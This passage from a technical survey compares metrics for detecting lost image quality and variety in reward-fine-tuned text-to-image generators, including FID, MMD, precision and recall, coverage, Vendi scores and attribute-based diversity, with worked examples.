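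The kernel determines which differences MMD can detect. Kernel Inception Distance (KID) applies a cubic polynomial kernel to the Inception features, so it compares third-order moments, which include skewness, as well as means and covariances. As Chen notes, KID is therefore also zero when two sets agree up to third order. A Gaussian kernel, which decreases smoothly with the distance between two embeddings, has no such limit. The table compares the metrics on a single feature, with a Gaussian base of mean 0 and spread 1. The cubic kernel is (xy + 1)³ and the Gaussian kernel is exp(−(x − y)²/2).

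| Change in the generated images | Fréchet distance | MMD² with cubic kernel | MMD² with Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean moves from 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.58 | 0.047 |
| Spread falls from 1 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.69 | 0.061 |
| Only −1 and +1 remain | 0 | 0 | 0.044 |

The columns have different scales, so only values in the same column are comparable. Only the Gaussian kernel detects the collapse onto two pictures. Like FID, MMD gives a single unsigned number, but its separate terms can distinguish a shift in the mean from a loss of spread. With the Gaussian kernel, the average similarity between two images from the same set is 0.58 for the base model, 0.58 after the mean shifts, and 0.82 after the spread halves. Chen's signed measure compares this within-set similarity between the two sets.

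CMMD combines a Gaussian kernel with CLIP embeddings. *M3-Score* (2026) reports that CMMD's inventors showed FID can contradict human raters, miss gradual improvements and even improve when images are distorted, while CMMD behaved consistently in the same tests. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) cites CLIP's broader training, on 400 million captioned images, as one reason to prefer it to Inception. CMMD is harder to interpret for reward-tuned generators because many rewards also use CLIP embeddings, so training may already have changed the images in ways specific to that encoder.

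### How many images does FID need?

Two random samples from the same source have slightly different means and covariances. Every such difference increases FID, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. The covariance matrix of 2,048 features has about 2.1 million separate entries, which Heusel and colleagues estimated from 50,000 generated images.

Chen measured the error by comparing real images with other real images from the same dataset, where the correct FID is zero. With n = 2,000 images in each set, the FID was 24.3, and with n = 25,000 it was 1.99. The error shrank about 12-fold when n grew 12.5-fold, which suggests that it is roughly proportional to 1/n. A correction called FID∞ uses this pattern to extrapolate from FIDs computed at several sample sizes to an infinite one. Fitting FID = a + b/n to Chen's two values gives b = 48,500 and an extrapolated FID of a = 0.05, very close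 to the correct value.

Using the same number of images for every model makes comparisons fairer, but the error doesn't cancel completely, because it also depends on how varied the generated images are. A model that always produces the same picture, for example, has no sampling error of its own. At equal sample sizes, FID therefore slightly favours the less varied model, which makes collapse harder to detect.

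The error can also hide differences between generated images and photographs. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) reports an ImageNet experiment in which FID needed more than 2,000 samples to clearly separate synthetic images from real ones, while two other distances needed fewer.

The usual estimators of KID and CMMD are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero over many samples. A single estimate can therefore fall slightly below zero, as some of Chen's KID values did. But an unbiased metric can still be too noisy to detect a small change. In a simulation with 100 features and 100 images per set, Chen reduced the spread by between 5% and 25%, and a test based on KID detected the change less than a quarter of the time. Even with 1,000 images, FID detected a 5% reduction in only about three quarters of trials. A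 flat KID or FID curve is therefore weak evidence against a collapse in its early stages, when the loss of spread is still small.

### Real photographs as the reference

For text-to-image generators, FID traditionally compares images generated from captions in COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs of everyday scenes, with COCO photographs. This suits a generator meant to imitate such photographs, but people often use reward fine-tuning to move images away from them, for example towards artistic drawings. Any such move worsens FID, whether or not people like the resulting images.

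Two papers from 2023 showed that FID on COCO can contradict human preferences. In *Pick-a-Pic*, the FID ranking of models on COCO captions had a correlation of −0.90 with the ranking by human experts, so the models with the best FID tended to be the ones the experts liked least. PickScore's ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the experts'. Podell and colleagues reported that Stable Diffusion XL had a worse FID on COCO than versions 1.5 and 2.1, although people clearly preferred its images. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* notes that ImageReward agrees with human rankings better than FID does when the generator was not trained on COCO.

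A better encoder wouldn't solve this problem. If people prefer a dramatic illustration to a plain snapshot, a metric whose encoder detects the difference more reliably will also penalise the illustration more reliably. Stein and colleagues could bring the metric into line with human judgement because they had asked people which images looked real, rather than which they liked better.

If FID against photographs rises during reward fine-tuning, the generated images may have lost variety, moved towards a more polished style, or both, and FID alone cannot distinguish these causes. Sorokin and colleagues used 10,000 COCO images as the reference and found that FID got worse as training on HPS v2.1 raised the proxy reward. A separate measure of how much images for the same prompt differ also fell, so at least part of the change in FID probably came from a real loss of variety.

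### The base model as the reference

FID can also compare the fine-tuned model's images with the base model's images instead of with photographs. This measures drift, the distance between the two models' outputs. Passaro and colleagues prefer this comparison because it isolates what fine-tuning changed. The distance from photographs also includes whatever gap the base model had before fine-tuning.

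A drawback of measuring drift from the base model is that its faults become the standard. Suppose that, on one feature, photographs have a mean of 0 and the base model's images have a mean of 0.6 because it often draws malformed hands. Fine-tuning mostly fixes the hands and moves the mean to 0.2, and all three sets of images have a spread of 1. The FID against photographs falls from 0.36 to 0.04, but the FID against the base model rises from 0 to 0.16, so the repair counts as drift even though the images improved.

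Fine-tuning can't achieve anything without some drift from the base model. Raising Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95 requires replacing many incorrect images with correct ones, which adds to the distance from the base model. It is fairer to compare drift between models that have reached the same proxy reward. Even then, the model that drifted less may just have kept more of the base model's flaws. Passaro and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, which rewards closeness to the base model, preserves that model's biases along with its diversity.

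### Drift for one prompt at a time

A single FID computed over many prompts can miss a collapse within each prompt, as can an average distance over all pairs of images. Suppose a feature has a total variance of 1, with 90% from differences between prompts and 10% from differences between seeds. If every prompt then collapses onto its own average image, the standard deviation over all images falls only from 1 to √0.9, or 0.949, and the FID is 0.0026. Within each prompt, the standard deviation falls from √0.1, or 0.316, to zero, and the FID is 0.1, about 38 times as large. Sorokin and colleagues similarly describe the usual FID as insensitive to variation at the level of individual prompts.

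Passaro and colleagues therefore compute drift separately for each prompt. Each model generates 64 images for each of 256 prompts, a fixed random selection from a test set. For each prompt, they compute the Fréchet distance between the fine-tuned model's images and the base model's, then average over the prompts. They do this once with Inception-v3 features and once with DINOv2 features.

The resulting values are very large. The released Flow-GRPO model, fine-tuned on GenEval, has a drift of 114 with Inception features and 1,019 with DINOv2 features. By comparison, Heusel and colleagues reported FIDs of 12.5 and 21.4 for two ways of training a GAN on celebrity faces, using 50,000 generated images. Much of the 114 may be sampling error, because 64 images are far too few to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features. It is therefore weaker evidence of a badly broken generator than an ordinary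 FID of 114 would be. Passaro and colleagues warn that their values are meaningful only relative to one another.

An idealised example shows how much FID depends on sample size. Suppose the images for one prompt vary equally and independently in all 2,048 features, with a total variance of V. With unlimited images, the base model compared with itself would score 0, and a model that had collapsed onto one typical image would score 2V. With 64 images in each set, two separate samples from the base model would score about 1.7V, because 64 points spread across 2,048 dimensions hardly overlap. The model that had collapsed onto a typical image would still score about 2V, only slightly more. A model that had collapsed onto the average of the base model's images would score about V, which is lower than the base model's score against itself.

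Real features tend to vary together, so the distortion should be smaller in practice. But it still makes collapse harder to detect, because sampling error raises the score of a varied model more than that of a collapsed one. Even the relative comparison that Passaro and colleagues recommend is therefore safest between models with similar diversity, and measurements of drift need to be accompanied by a direct measure of diversity.

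Judging how much of a drift value is sampling error requires a noise floor, which is the base model's score against itself. The two sets of base-model images must come from different seeds. Passaro and colleagues start every model from the same 64 noise seeds, so the base model would reproduce the reference images and score exactly zero. They leave its entry blank in their results. To get a proper floor, one could generate another 64 base images per prompt with new seeds, compute their distance to the original 64, and average over the prompts. Passaro and colleagues compute a related floor from two halves of a set of 28,800 base-model images, but use it only to calibrate a training reward.

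The floor is a point of comparison, but subtracting it from every model's result would hide part of a collapse. The error is smaller for a model that has lost variety, as the idealised example shows.

### Changed images or changed sampling

The KL penalty and drift both measure distance from the base model. The KL penalty compares the fine-tuned and base models' predictions during denoising (their velocities, in a flow-matching model), while drift compares the images they generate.

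A model can change the picture it makes from each seed without changing its overall distribution of pictures. For example, two independent features might each have mean 0 and spread 1 in both the noise and the finished images, so that the points form a round cloud. If a steady rotation added to the velocity moves every point a quarter turn around the centre on its way from noise to image, each seed gives a different picture but the cloud as a whole stays the same. The average squared change in velocity is (4/3)(π/2)², or about 3.3, while the true drift is zero. Drift measured on 64 images would be near the noise floor, since the rotated model's images are effectively a fresh sample from the base model.

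A small penalty does limit how far the images can move, because with suitable weights on the denoising steps, the penalty is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the distributions of finished images. Passaro and colleagues note that some faster training methods choose the weights by rule of thumb, which weakens this guarantee.

The KL divergence and the Fréchet distance rank changes to a model differently, even when both are computed on the finished images. In the single-feature example, shifting the mean by 0.5 and halving the spread both gave a Fréchet distance of 0.25. The KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the base model is 0.125 for the shift and about 0.32 for the halved spread, so it is more than twice as large for the loss of variety. As the spread approaches zero, the KL divergence grows without limit, while the Fréchet distance approaches 1.

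## Can precision and recall tell lost quality from lost variety?

FID combines two faults, poor images and missing variety, into one score, while precision and recall measure them separately. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble the reference set, and recall is the share of the reference set that the generator covers. A generator that makes good images with little variety should therefore have high precision and low recall. But this result depends on the rule for deciding that an image is covered and, after reward fine-tuning, on the reference set.

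### Two generators with nearly the same FID

In *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018) compared two GANs trained on handwritten digits. The models' FIDs were 32 and 29. The first produced realistic digits but only some of the ten kinds, while the second produced poor digits that seemed to cover all ten.

To separate such cases, Sajjadi and colleagues look for a component that the two distributions share. If P is the reference distribution and Q the generator's, then Q has precision α at recall β when

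P = βμ + (1 − β)ν_P and Q = αμ + (1 − α)ν_Q.

Here μ is the shared part, ν_P is what the generator misses and ν_Q is what it adds. Different choices of μ give different pairs of precision and recall values, which form a curve. Suppose the base model draws a teapot in four styles equally often, and the fine-tuned model draws one style 97% of the time and the others 1% each. The curve then runs from a precision of 1 at a recall of 0.26 to a precision of 0.04 at a recall of 1. It reflects the concentration on one style even though the fine-tuned model still draws all four.

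To compare generated images with real ones, Sajjadi and colleagues sort the embeddings of both sets into 20 clusters and compare how many images from each set fall into each cluster. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, found that this method can mistake lost variety for lost quality. Of four versions of a face generator, the method gave the lowest precision to one whose faces were good but very alike. They suspect that these similar images had formed clusters of their own, with no real photographs in them.

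### A ball around each image

Their replacement, now the usual version, checks only whether each image lies in the region that the other set occupies. It has four steps:

1. Embed equal numbers of reference and generated images with VGG-16, a classifier trained on ImageNet.
2. Around each reference image, draw a ball that reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour among the reference images. Do the same within the generated set.
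3. Precision is the share of generated images that lie inside at least one reference ball.
4. Recall is the share of reference images that lie inside at least one generated ball.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues use 50,000 images per set and k = 3, but a smaller example with k = 1 and a single feature can be worked out by hand. Six reference images lie at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and six generated images lie at 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.4 and 2.5. Each reference image is 1 away from its nearest neighbour, so the reference balls have a radius of 1 and together cover −1 to 6. All six generated images fall inside, so precision is 1. The generated images are only 0.1 apart, so their balls cover 1.9 to 2.6. Only the reference image at 2 falls inside, so recall is 1/6. Swapping the two sets changes precision to 1/6 and recall to 1 but leaves FID the same.

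Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested precision and recall on StyleGAN, whose users can restrict the random input to values near the average. This is called truncation, and it gives better faces with less variety. At full truncation, recall was zero and precision was high. Two versions of the model had about the same FID, although one made good but less varied faces and the other made faces that were nearly all broken. Their precision scores were clearly different.

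Recall also falls when a generator loses variety among images that varied little to begin with. A generator trained on ImageNet had very low recall for lemons and broccoli, although its FIDs for those classes were quite good. Photographs of lemons differ little from one another, so a generator can miss most of that variety and still be close to them in absolute distance. The same would apply to a prompt for which even the base model produces fairly similar images.

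### Strays, settings and fading styles

A single outlier among the generated images can inflate recall. If the generated image at 2.5 in the example above were at 8.0 instead, it would resemble nothing in the reference set. Its nearest neighbour would be 5.6 away, so its ball would reach from 2.4 to 13.6 and include the reference images at 3, 4 and 5. Recall would rise from 1/6 to 4/6, although the generator had come no closer to those images. In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) found a milder effect in real output, where adding distorted and atypical images to a StyleGAN sample raised recall by more than 11% for celebrity faces and 15% for bedrooms. A fine-tuned model that mostly repeats itself but sometimes produces a broken picture could therefore look more varied than it is.

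The absolute values are also hard to interpret. Naeem and colleagues drew both sets from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian, so nothing was missing, and got a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.67. A larger k makes the balls bigger, which raises both numbers. In the six-point example, setting k to 5 doubles recall to 2/6.

The effect of the encoder varies. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues got much the same results on faces with Inception-v3 as with VGG-16. But for pictures of sound spectra, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs, Naeem and colleagues got a recall of 0.03 with a trained VGG-16 and 0.57 with one with random weights.

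Recall's most serious weakness for reward fine-tuning is that it doesn't measure how often each kind of image appears. Naeem and colleagues built a distribution with ten clusters and gradually reduced nine of them together. Recall hardly changed until the remaining cluster held 90% of the samples, and they found the same with handwritten digits. This experiment resembles maximising a reward under a KL penalty, which makes all the lower-scoring styles rarer at the same time. In the earlier example with four teapot styles and β = 0.1, the best style makes up 64% of the output, but recall could still look normal.

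### Density and coverage

Naeem and colleagues propose two replacements for precision and recall that use only the balls around reference images. Stray points affect these balls less, because a set of real photographs has fewer of them than a set of generated images. Coverage is the share of reference images whose ball contains at least one generated image. Density is the average number of reference balls that a generated image lies in, divided by k.

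In the six-point example, the balls around 1, 2 and 3 contain generated images, if one counts the image at 2.0 that lies exactly on the edge of the first. Coverage is 3/6, and it stays at 3/6 when the stray image moves to 8.0. But 3/6 is barely a sign of collapse here. For two samples from the same distribution, with N reference and M generated images, Naeem and colleagues show that the expected coverage is

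1 − [(N − 1)…(N − k)] / [(M + N − 1)…(M + N − k)].

With six images per set and k = 1, a perfect generator's expected coverage is 0.55, barely higher than the collapsed generator's. With 10,000 images per set and k = 5, the paper's recommended settings, it is 0.97. Because the formula holds for any kind of data, the coverage to expect when nothing is lost is known in advance, which is not true of recall. Coverage also fell steadily as the nine clusters faded.

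But coverage can also fail to detect lost variety when embeddings have many dimensions. Suppose the reference images vary equally and independently in many features, with a total variance of V. Any two of them are then about 1.41√V apart, so that is roughly the radius of every reference ball. If fine-tuning halves the spread of the generated images around the same average, they are only about 1.12√V from each reference image. Every reference ball then contains generated images, so coverage is 1, as if no variety had been lost. The generated images are now about 0.71√V from each other, so their balls are too small to reach any reference image. Recall is therefore 0, even though half the spread remains.

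Density shows what has happened in this case because every generated image lies in every reference ball, which raises density to N/k. With 1,000 reference images and k = 5, density is 200, compared with an expected value of 1 for a perfect match. A density far above 1 is therefore better read as a warning of collapse than as a sign of quality.

### Twelve metrics on artificial data

*Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested these metrics and four later pairs with 14 sanity checks. Each check uses simple artificial distributions whose difference is known, usually with 1,000 points per set, and code decides whether a metric passes. Density reached about 200 in some checks. It met 18 of the 30 pass-or-fail criteria, more than any other metric, and no diversity metric met more than 13.

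The table shows the checks closest to what reward fine-tuning does. A pass means the metric moved in the right way, even if its values were inaccurate. Probabilistic recall, one of the later proposals, gives all the balls the same radius and replaces the yes-or-no decision with a probability that falls with distance.

| Difference between the two sets | Recall | Coverage | Probabilistic recall |
|---|---|---|---|
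| Generated spread too small or too large | pass | fail | pass |
| Clusters vanish one at a time | pass | pass | pass |
| Nine of ten clusters fade together | fail | pass | pass |
| One stray point | fail | pass | pass |
| One feature differs, many others match | fail | fail | fail |

The check in the last row matters for style narrowing. A large shift in one feature was lost among up to 1,000 matching features, because all of these metrics depend on overall distance. A warm light that appears in every picture may likewise affect only a few directions in the embedding, and then none of these metrics would change much.

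Räisä and colleagues conclude that all current metrics of this kind are flawed and that none can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms. Many values were still changing with 10,000 points per set. They defend testing on artificial data by arguing that a metric that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. That is fair, but many of their criteria are strict, requiring a value within 0.05 of 0 or 1. Meeting them matters less when comparing checkpoints of one model under the same settings. For that purpose, the results support computing several metrics with different weaknesses. Probabilistic recall looks like the best single choice, although its values often failed to reach 0 or 1 when they should have.

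### Counting the images a generator can reach

To compute the Image Retrieval Score (IRS), Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them*, find the nearest reference image for each generated image and count how many different reference images turn up. They then estimate how many would turn up with unlimited sampling. This method doesn't use balls or a choice of k.

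The estimate models generation as drawing with replacement from s equally likely reference images. After n draws, the expected number of different images is s(1 − (1 − 1/s)ⁿ). Suppose the reference set has 1,000 images, and 100 generated images retrieve 60 different ones. A generator that could reach all 1,000 would have retrieved about 95. The value of s that best fits 60 is about 88, so the estimated reach is 8.8% of the reference set. The method gives a confidence interval, which is wide when n is small.

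Encoders distort this score too, so even new real photographs retrieve fewer different reference images than they should. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore divide the generator's score by the score of real images. For a generator of heart ultrasound videos, real test frames reached an estimated 86% of the training videos and synthetic frames 12.3%, which gives an adjusted score of 14.3%.

IRS was tested on real ImageNet photographs after some classes had been removed, so the true share of remaining variety was known. IRS followed that share almost linearly and reached 100% when all the classes were present. Recall levelled off at about 0.8. Coverage reached 0.97 but was much too high when only a few classes were left.

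IRS also separated generators with nearly the same recall. Between the smallest version of the ImageNet generator EDM-2 and one of the largest, recall rose from 0.65 to 0.71, while IRS rose from 46% to 77%, the highest of any model tested. Part of that contrast may come from the encoders, since IRS used SwAV features and recall used Inception features.

Dombrowski and colleagues interpret the 77% as a limit that holds however many images one generates. That follows only if the generator produces all the images it can reach equally often, and a reward-tuned model does not. Suppose 90% of a model's output matches 100 reference images and 10% matches the other 900. The model can reach all 1,000, but 100 samples would retrieve about 70 different images and give an estimated reach of 13%, while 10,000 samples would give 70%. This is partly an advantage for detecting overoptimization, because the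 score falls as output becomes concentrated, even before the model loses the ability to produce any image. It also means that scores are comparable only at the same sample size.

Researchers can choose a reference set to fit their question. For a text-to-image model, Dombrowski and colleagues generated a reference set with equal numbers of men and women in several occupations, then prompted for the occupation alone. The score was about 50% each time, as one would expect if nearly all the people were of one gender. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model would work the same way, and a later score for style coverage builds on this idea.

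### Recall after reward fine-tuning

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* has the fullest set of recall figures for reward-tuned image generators. Liu and colleagues use the base model's own images as the reference, with 40 prompts, 40 images per prompt and k = 10. Their table also includes CADS, which involves no reward training and adds noise to the prompt's embedding during sampling to get more varied images, and DRIFT, their proposed training method, which gives the model a bonus for images that differ from the rest of their group.

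| Method | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, HPS v2 | SD 3.5 Medium, PickScore | SD 3.5 Medium, HPS v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CADS | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| DDPO | 0.22 | 0.33 | – | – |
| GRPO | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| DRIFT | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

The base model scores 1.00 only because all the models share the same seeds, so its images are compared with themselves. A fresh sample from the base model would probably score well below 1, as the two identical Gaussians did, so the drop to 0.20 or 0.07 is smaller than it looks. It is still large compared with the drop for CADS, which deliberately changes the sampling but keeps about two thirds of the score.

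The CADS row also shows that low recall does not always mean low variety. CADS images for the same prompt were farther apart on average than the base model's, but their recall was a third lower. Recall against the base model falls when images move away from the base model's images, as well as when they become more alike. In the six-point example, generated images at 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 are as varied as the reference images but have a recall of 0.

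A similar effect may hide part of DRIFT's benefit. When Liu and colleagues repeated the PickScore comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 100 prompts, DRIFT and GRPO with a KL penalty both had a recall of 0.34. But images for the same prompt were about a third further apart with DRIFT, and its FID against the base model was higher (22 compared with 18). The most likely explanation is that DRIFT kept more variety but moved further from the base model.

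Precision could help here, but Liu and colleagues report only recall. High precision with low recall would suggest that the model now produces only part of the base model's range of images. Low precision with low recall would suggest that it now produces images outside that range, and neither number would then show how varied those images are. Low precision also wouldn't necessarily mean poor quality, because correcting the base model's faults counts as moving away from it, as it does with drift.

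Few other papers on reward fine-tuning appear to report recall, and the clearest examples use ImageNet classes instead of free text. *AR-GRPO* (2025) fine-tuned LlamaGen, which builds an image piece by piece like a language model, and reports precision and recall alongside a slightly worse FID and a better Inception Score. *Flow-Map GRPO* (2026) reports that FID, precision and recall all improved with the full version of its method. However, its reward was the MMD between whole sets of images, which directly trained the model to match the real distribution, so the result doesn't show what happens to recall under a reward that scores one image at a time.

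The scarcity probably has a practical cause. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 real photographs per class, which can serve as a reference for what the generator should cover. Nobody has a comparable collection for "an astronaut on a rainbow unicorn", so researchers must either use photographs that don't match the prompts or use the base model as the reference, which introduces ambiguity. Measuring distances between pairs of generated images doesn't require a reference set.

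## How is variety among images for one prompt measured?

To measure pairwise diversity, one fixes a prompt, generates an image from each of N random seeds, embeds the images and averages the distance d over all pairs:

D = [2 / (N(N − 1))] Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over i < j.

A model's within-prompt diversity is the average of D over many prompts. *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, by Liu and colleagues, uses 40 images per prompt, which gives 780 pairs. It also uses the same seeds for every model, so no model benefits from more varied starting noise.

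### What each distance responds to

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares two images location by location. According to *CLPIPS* (2026), it passes both through an image classifier such as AlexNet or VGG, normalises the activations of several layers, and takes a weighted distance between the two images' activations. Its developers fitted it to human judgements of low-level distortions, so it responds to texture, sharpness, colour and position. LPIPS can be large even for two images with the same content, such as the same dog on opposite sides of the frame.

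A CLIP distance depends mostly on what captions usually mention, such as the subject, setting and style, so images of two terriers in different poses may be close together. DINO encoders learn without captions, so their distances also reflect shape and layout that a caption leaves out. DreamSim starts from encoders like these and adds training on human judgements of synthetic images that differ in content and arrangement. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) uses DreamSim to measure "mid-level" similarity, between fine texture and general subject.

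*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses LPIPS and DreamSim together to detect a loss of diversity. If DreamSim falls while LPIPS stays high, the model is probably repeating a composition with different surface detail.

### The length of the average embedding

Most scores of this kind use cosine distance. Each embedding is scaled to length 1, and the distance between embeddings z and z′ is 1 − z·z′. For two independent images from the same model, the average of z·z′ is m·m, where m is the mean embedding. Therefore

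D = 1 − ‖m‖².

If every image has the same embedding, the mean has length 1 and D is 0. If the embeddings point in many directions, they partly cancel, the mean gets shorter and D rises. Passaro and colleagues note that D also equals the total variance of the normalised embeddings.

With a finite sample, ‖m‖² includes each image's comparison with itself. The recipe leaves out these self-comparisons, which multiplies the result by N/(N − 1). Some researchers use squared Euclidean distance instead of cosine distance. For embeddings of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, so scores from different papers may differ by a factor of two for this reason alone.

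D depends only on the length of one average vector, so a model that alternates between two very different pictures can get the same score as one that produces many moderately different ones.

### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that uses the whole table of similarities. Let K be the n × n matrix whose entry Kᵢⱼ is the similarity of images i and j, with 1 for identical images. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, then

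Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The eigenvalues add up to 1, so the score is the exponential of an entropy, like the effective number of teapot styles calculated earlier. The score is 1 if all n images are identical and n if every pair of images has zero similarity. If the images fall into groups of exact duplicates, and different groups have zero similarity, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the set.

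The two measures are easy to compare on a set of four images in which any two are either identical (distance 0) or completely different (distance 1).

| Four images | Pairs that differ | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 of 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Three copies and one different image | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Two pairs of duplicates | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 2 |
| One pair of duplicates and two different images | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 2.83 |
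| All different | 6 of 6 | 1 | 4 |

The two measures rank these sets in the same order but put different gaps between their scores, and this mismatch grows with the number of kinds of image. A model that draws 20 wholly different pictures equally often has a mean distance of 0.95. If fine-tuning removes half of them, the mean distance falls only to 0.90, while the Vendi score of a large sample falls from 20 to 10.

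The Vendi score also reflects how features combine. Suppose teapots are round or square and blue or red, and two teapots have a similarity of 0.5 if they share only one of these features. A set of two round blue teapots and two square red ones has a mean pairwise distance of 0.67, and so does a set with one teapot of each combination. The Vendi score is 2 for the first set and 2.83 for the second.

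### Where the scores go wrong

Mean pairwise distance and the Vendi score can rank two sets of images in opposite orders. Suppose one model's 100 images consist of 72 copies of one picture and 28 pictures that appear once each, while another model's consist of 50 copies each of two pictures. The second set is slightly more varied by mean distance (0.51 versus 0.48), but the first is much more varied by Vendi score (4.6 versus 2).

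*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) introduces versions of the score that give rare items more or less weight. It recommends low orders for measuring diversity and the infinite order for detecting duplicates. At infinite order, the score is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, which gives 1.39 and 2 in this example. This version is better for finding mode collapse, because a few unusual images can't raise the score much when one picture appears 72 times.

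An effective number also depends on the similarities used to compute it, so it may not match the number of images a viewer would consider distinct. If eight images all look equally distinct to a viewer but every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.8, their Vendi score is about 2.2. Encoders can assign different similarities to the same images, so values from different encoders are not comparable.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, looked for cases where existing measures give misleading results. With 16 points in a unit square, placing four on each corner gave a mean pairwise distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while spreading them over the whole square gave 0.71. Maximising mean pairwise distance pushes points to the edges and leaves the middle empty.

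They also found a set of three points whose Vendi score fell from 1.941 to 1.916 when one point moved away from the other two. This can happen with cosine similarity because reversing an embedding's direction doesn't change the eigenvalues, so nearly opposite embeddings count as nearly alike.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three requirements for a diversity measure. Increasing any distance between items should raise the score, adding a duplicate should always score lower than adding a new item, and small changes in distance should cause small changes in the score. None of the existing measures they examined met all three. They constructed two that do, but both take too long to compute to be practical. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) offers a measure that meets the requirements for points in Euclidean space, such as image embeddings.

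In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 measures on simulated data and Wikipedia sentences. They separately varied the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, and how different the categories were. Mean pairwise distance did worse than the Vendi score and several others on all three, and they advise against using it. But their sets had 10,000 items and contained no images, and mean pairwise distance did noticeably better on some tests with a different text encoder. The result is a good reason to report a second measure, but it is weak evidence about which measure works best on 40 images for one prompt.

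### Counting attributes

Another approach is to measure how much specific attributes vary. *GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to list attributes for each concept, such as the shape of a cookie, and a vision model to identify the attribute in every image. The score is the entropy of the answers divided by its maximum. If 98% of cookies are round, 2% are square and there are six possible shapes, the score is about 0.05. Across 405 combinations of concept and attribute, none of the 12 generators averaged above 0.64.

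*DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) covers 30 everyday objects and 494 attributes. A vision model scores how clearly each attribute appears in the images. The "Does-It" metric is 1 minus the average absolute difference between each attribute's mean score and that of its alternatives. Suppose a model is asked for a table, and its images average 0.9 for wood and 0.1 each for metal, glass and plastic. The differences are 0.8 for wood and −0.27 for each of the others, so the metric is 0.6. If all four materials had equal scores, it would be 1.

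Teotia and colleagues also test whether a model can produce an attribute when the prompt asks for it. An older Stable Diffusion model rarely varied the colour of refrigerators by default but could do so when asked. The same test could show whether a fine-tuned model has only narrowed its default output or has lost the ability to produce certain attributes.

### What changes the score without a change in the model

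Damage to images can raise diversity scores based on the distance between them. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, point out that a model could get high diversity by generating random noise, since no two noisy images are alike. LPIPS is probably the most vulnerable, because two copies of one photograph with different noise differ at every location. Broken images can raise it in the same way. Counting attributes doesn't solve this. An image of pure noise shows no attribute clearly, so all the attribute scores are about equal and the Does-It metric is close to 1.

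To keep faulty images from raising a diversity score, evaluators can check every image for quality and fit to the prompt, then compute diversity on equal numbers of images that pass. Albuquerque and colleagues confirmed that Imagen 3 and Imagen 2.5 matched their prompts equally well, so Imagen 3's greater variety was unlikely to come from more frequent mistakes. Even after filtering, models that follow prompts loosely may look more diverse. GRADE excludes images that don't show the requested concept, yet across the generators its diversity score correlated at 0.8 with the share of images it could not classify, most of which lacked the concept.

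Guidance strength has a large effect on measured variety. Teotia and colleagues ran one model at strengths of 2, 5 and 7.5, and its Does-It score fell from 0.839 to 0.809 and then 0.802. This 0.037 drop is bigger than the 0.030 gap between the most and least diverse of the four models they compared at a single strength. Some of the drop may not reflect a loss of variety, because the model also followed explicit requests less well at low guidance, and attributes that are harder to recognise raise the metric. Comparing checkpoints requires running them at the same guidance strength, and preferably repeating the comparison at several strengths, because fine-tuning can change how a model responds to guidance.

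The sampler can have a similar effect, as with CADS, which produced images with greater distances between them. Every model, including the base model, should therefore use the same sampler, number of steps and any added randomness.

Of the two main measures, the expected Vendi score depends on the number of seeds, while the expected mean distance does not. Suppose a model draws ten wholly different pictures equally often. Two random images differ 90% of the time, so the expected mean distance is 0.9 for any number of seeds. The Vendi score averages about 3.4 with four seeds and about 8.9 with 40. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) computes the Vendi score on four images and *Don't Settle at the Mode!* on eight, so their scores have different maximums. Within a study, using the same number of seeds for every model makes the scores comparable. More seeds are better, since a small sample can miss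 most of what a model produces.

The prompt also limits what can vary. "A dog" leaves the breed, pose and setting open, while "a black terrier asleep on a red sofa" leaves much less open. Pooling prompts raises measured diversity. In GRADE, the average score was 0.57 when images from six prompts for the same concept were combined and 0.44 for single prompts. Researchers can control for these effects by using the same prompts for all models and reporting each prompt's change from the base model. Short prompts are the better test of collapse, since a fine-tuned model may vary less on detailed prompts simply because it follows them more closely.

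### Do people agree with the scores?

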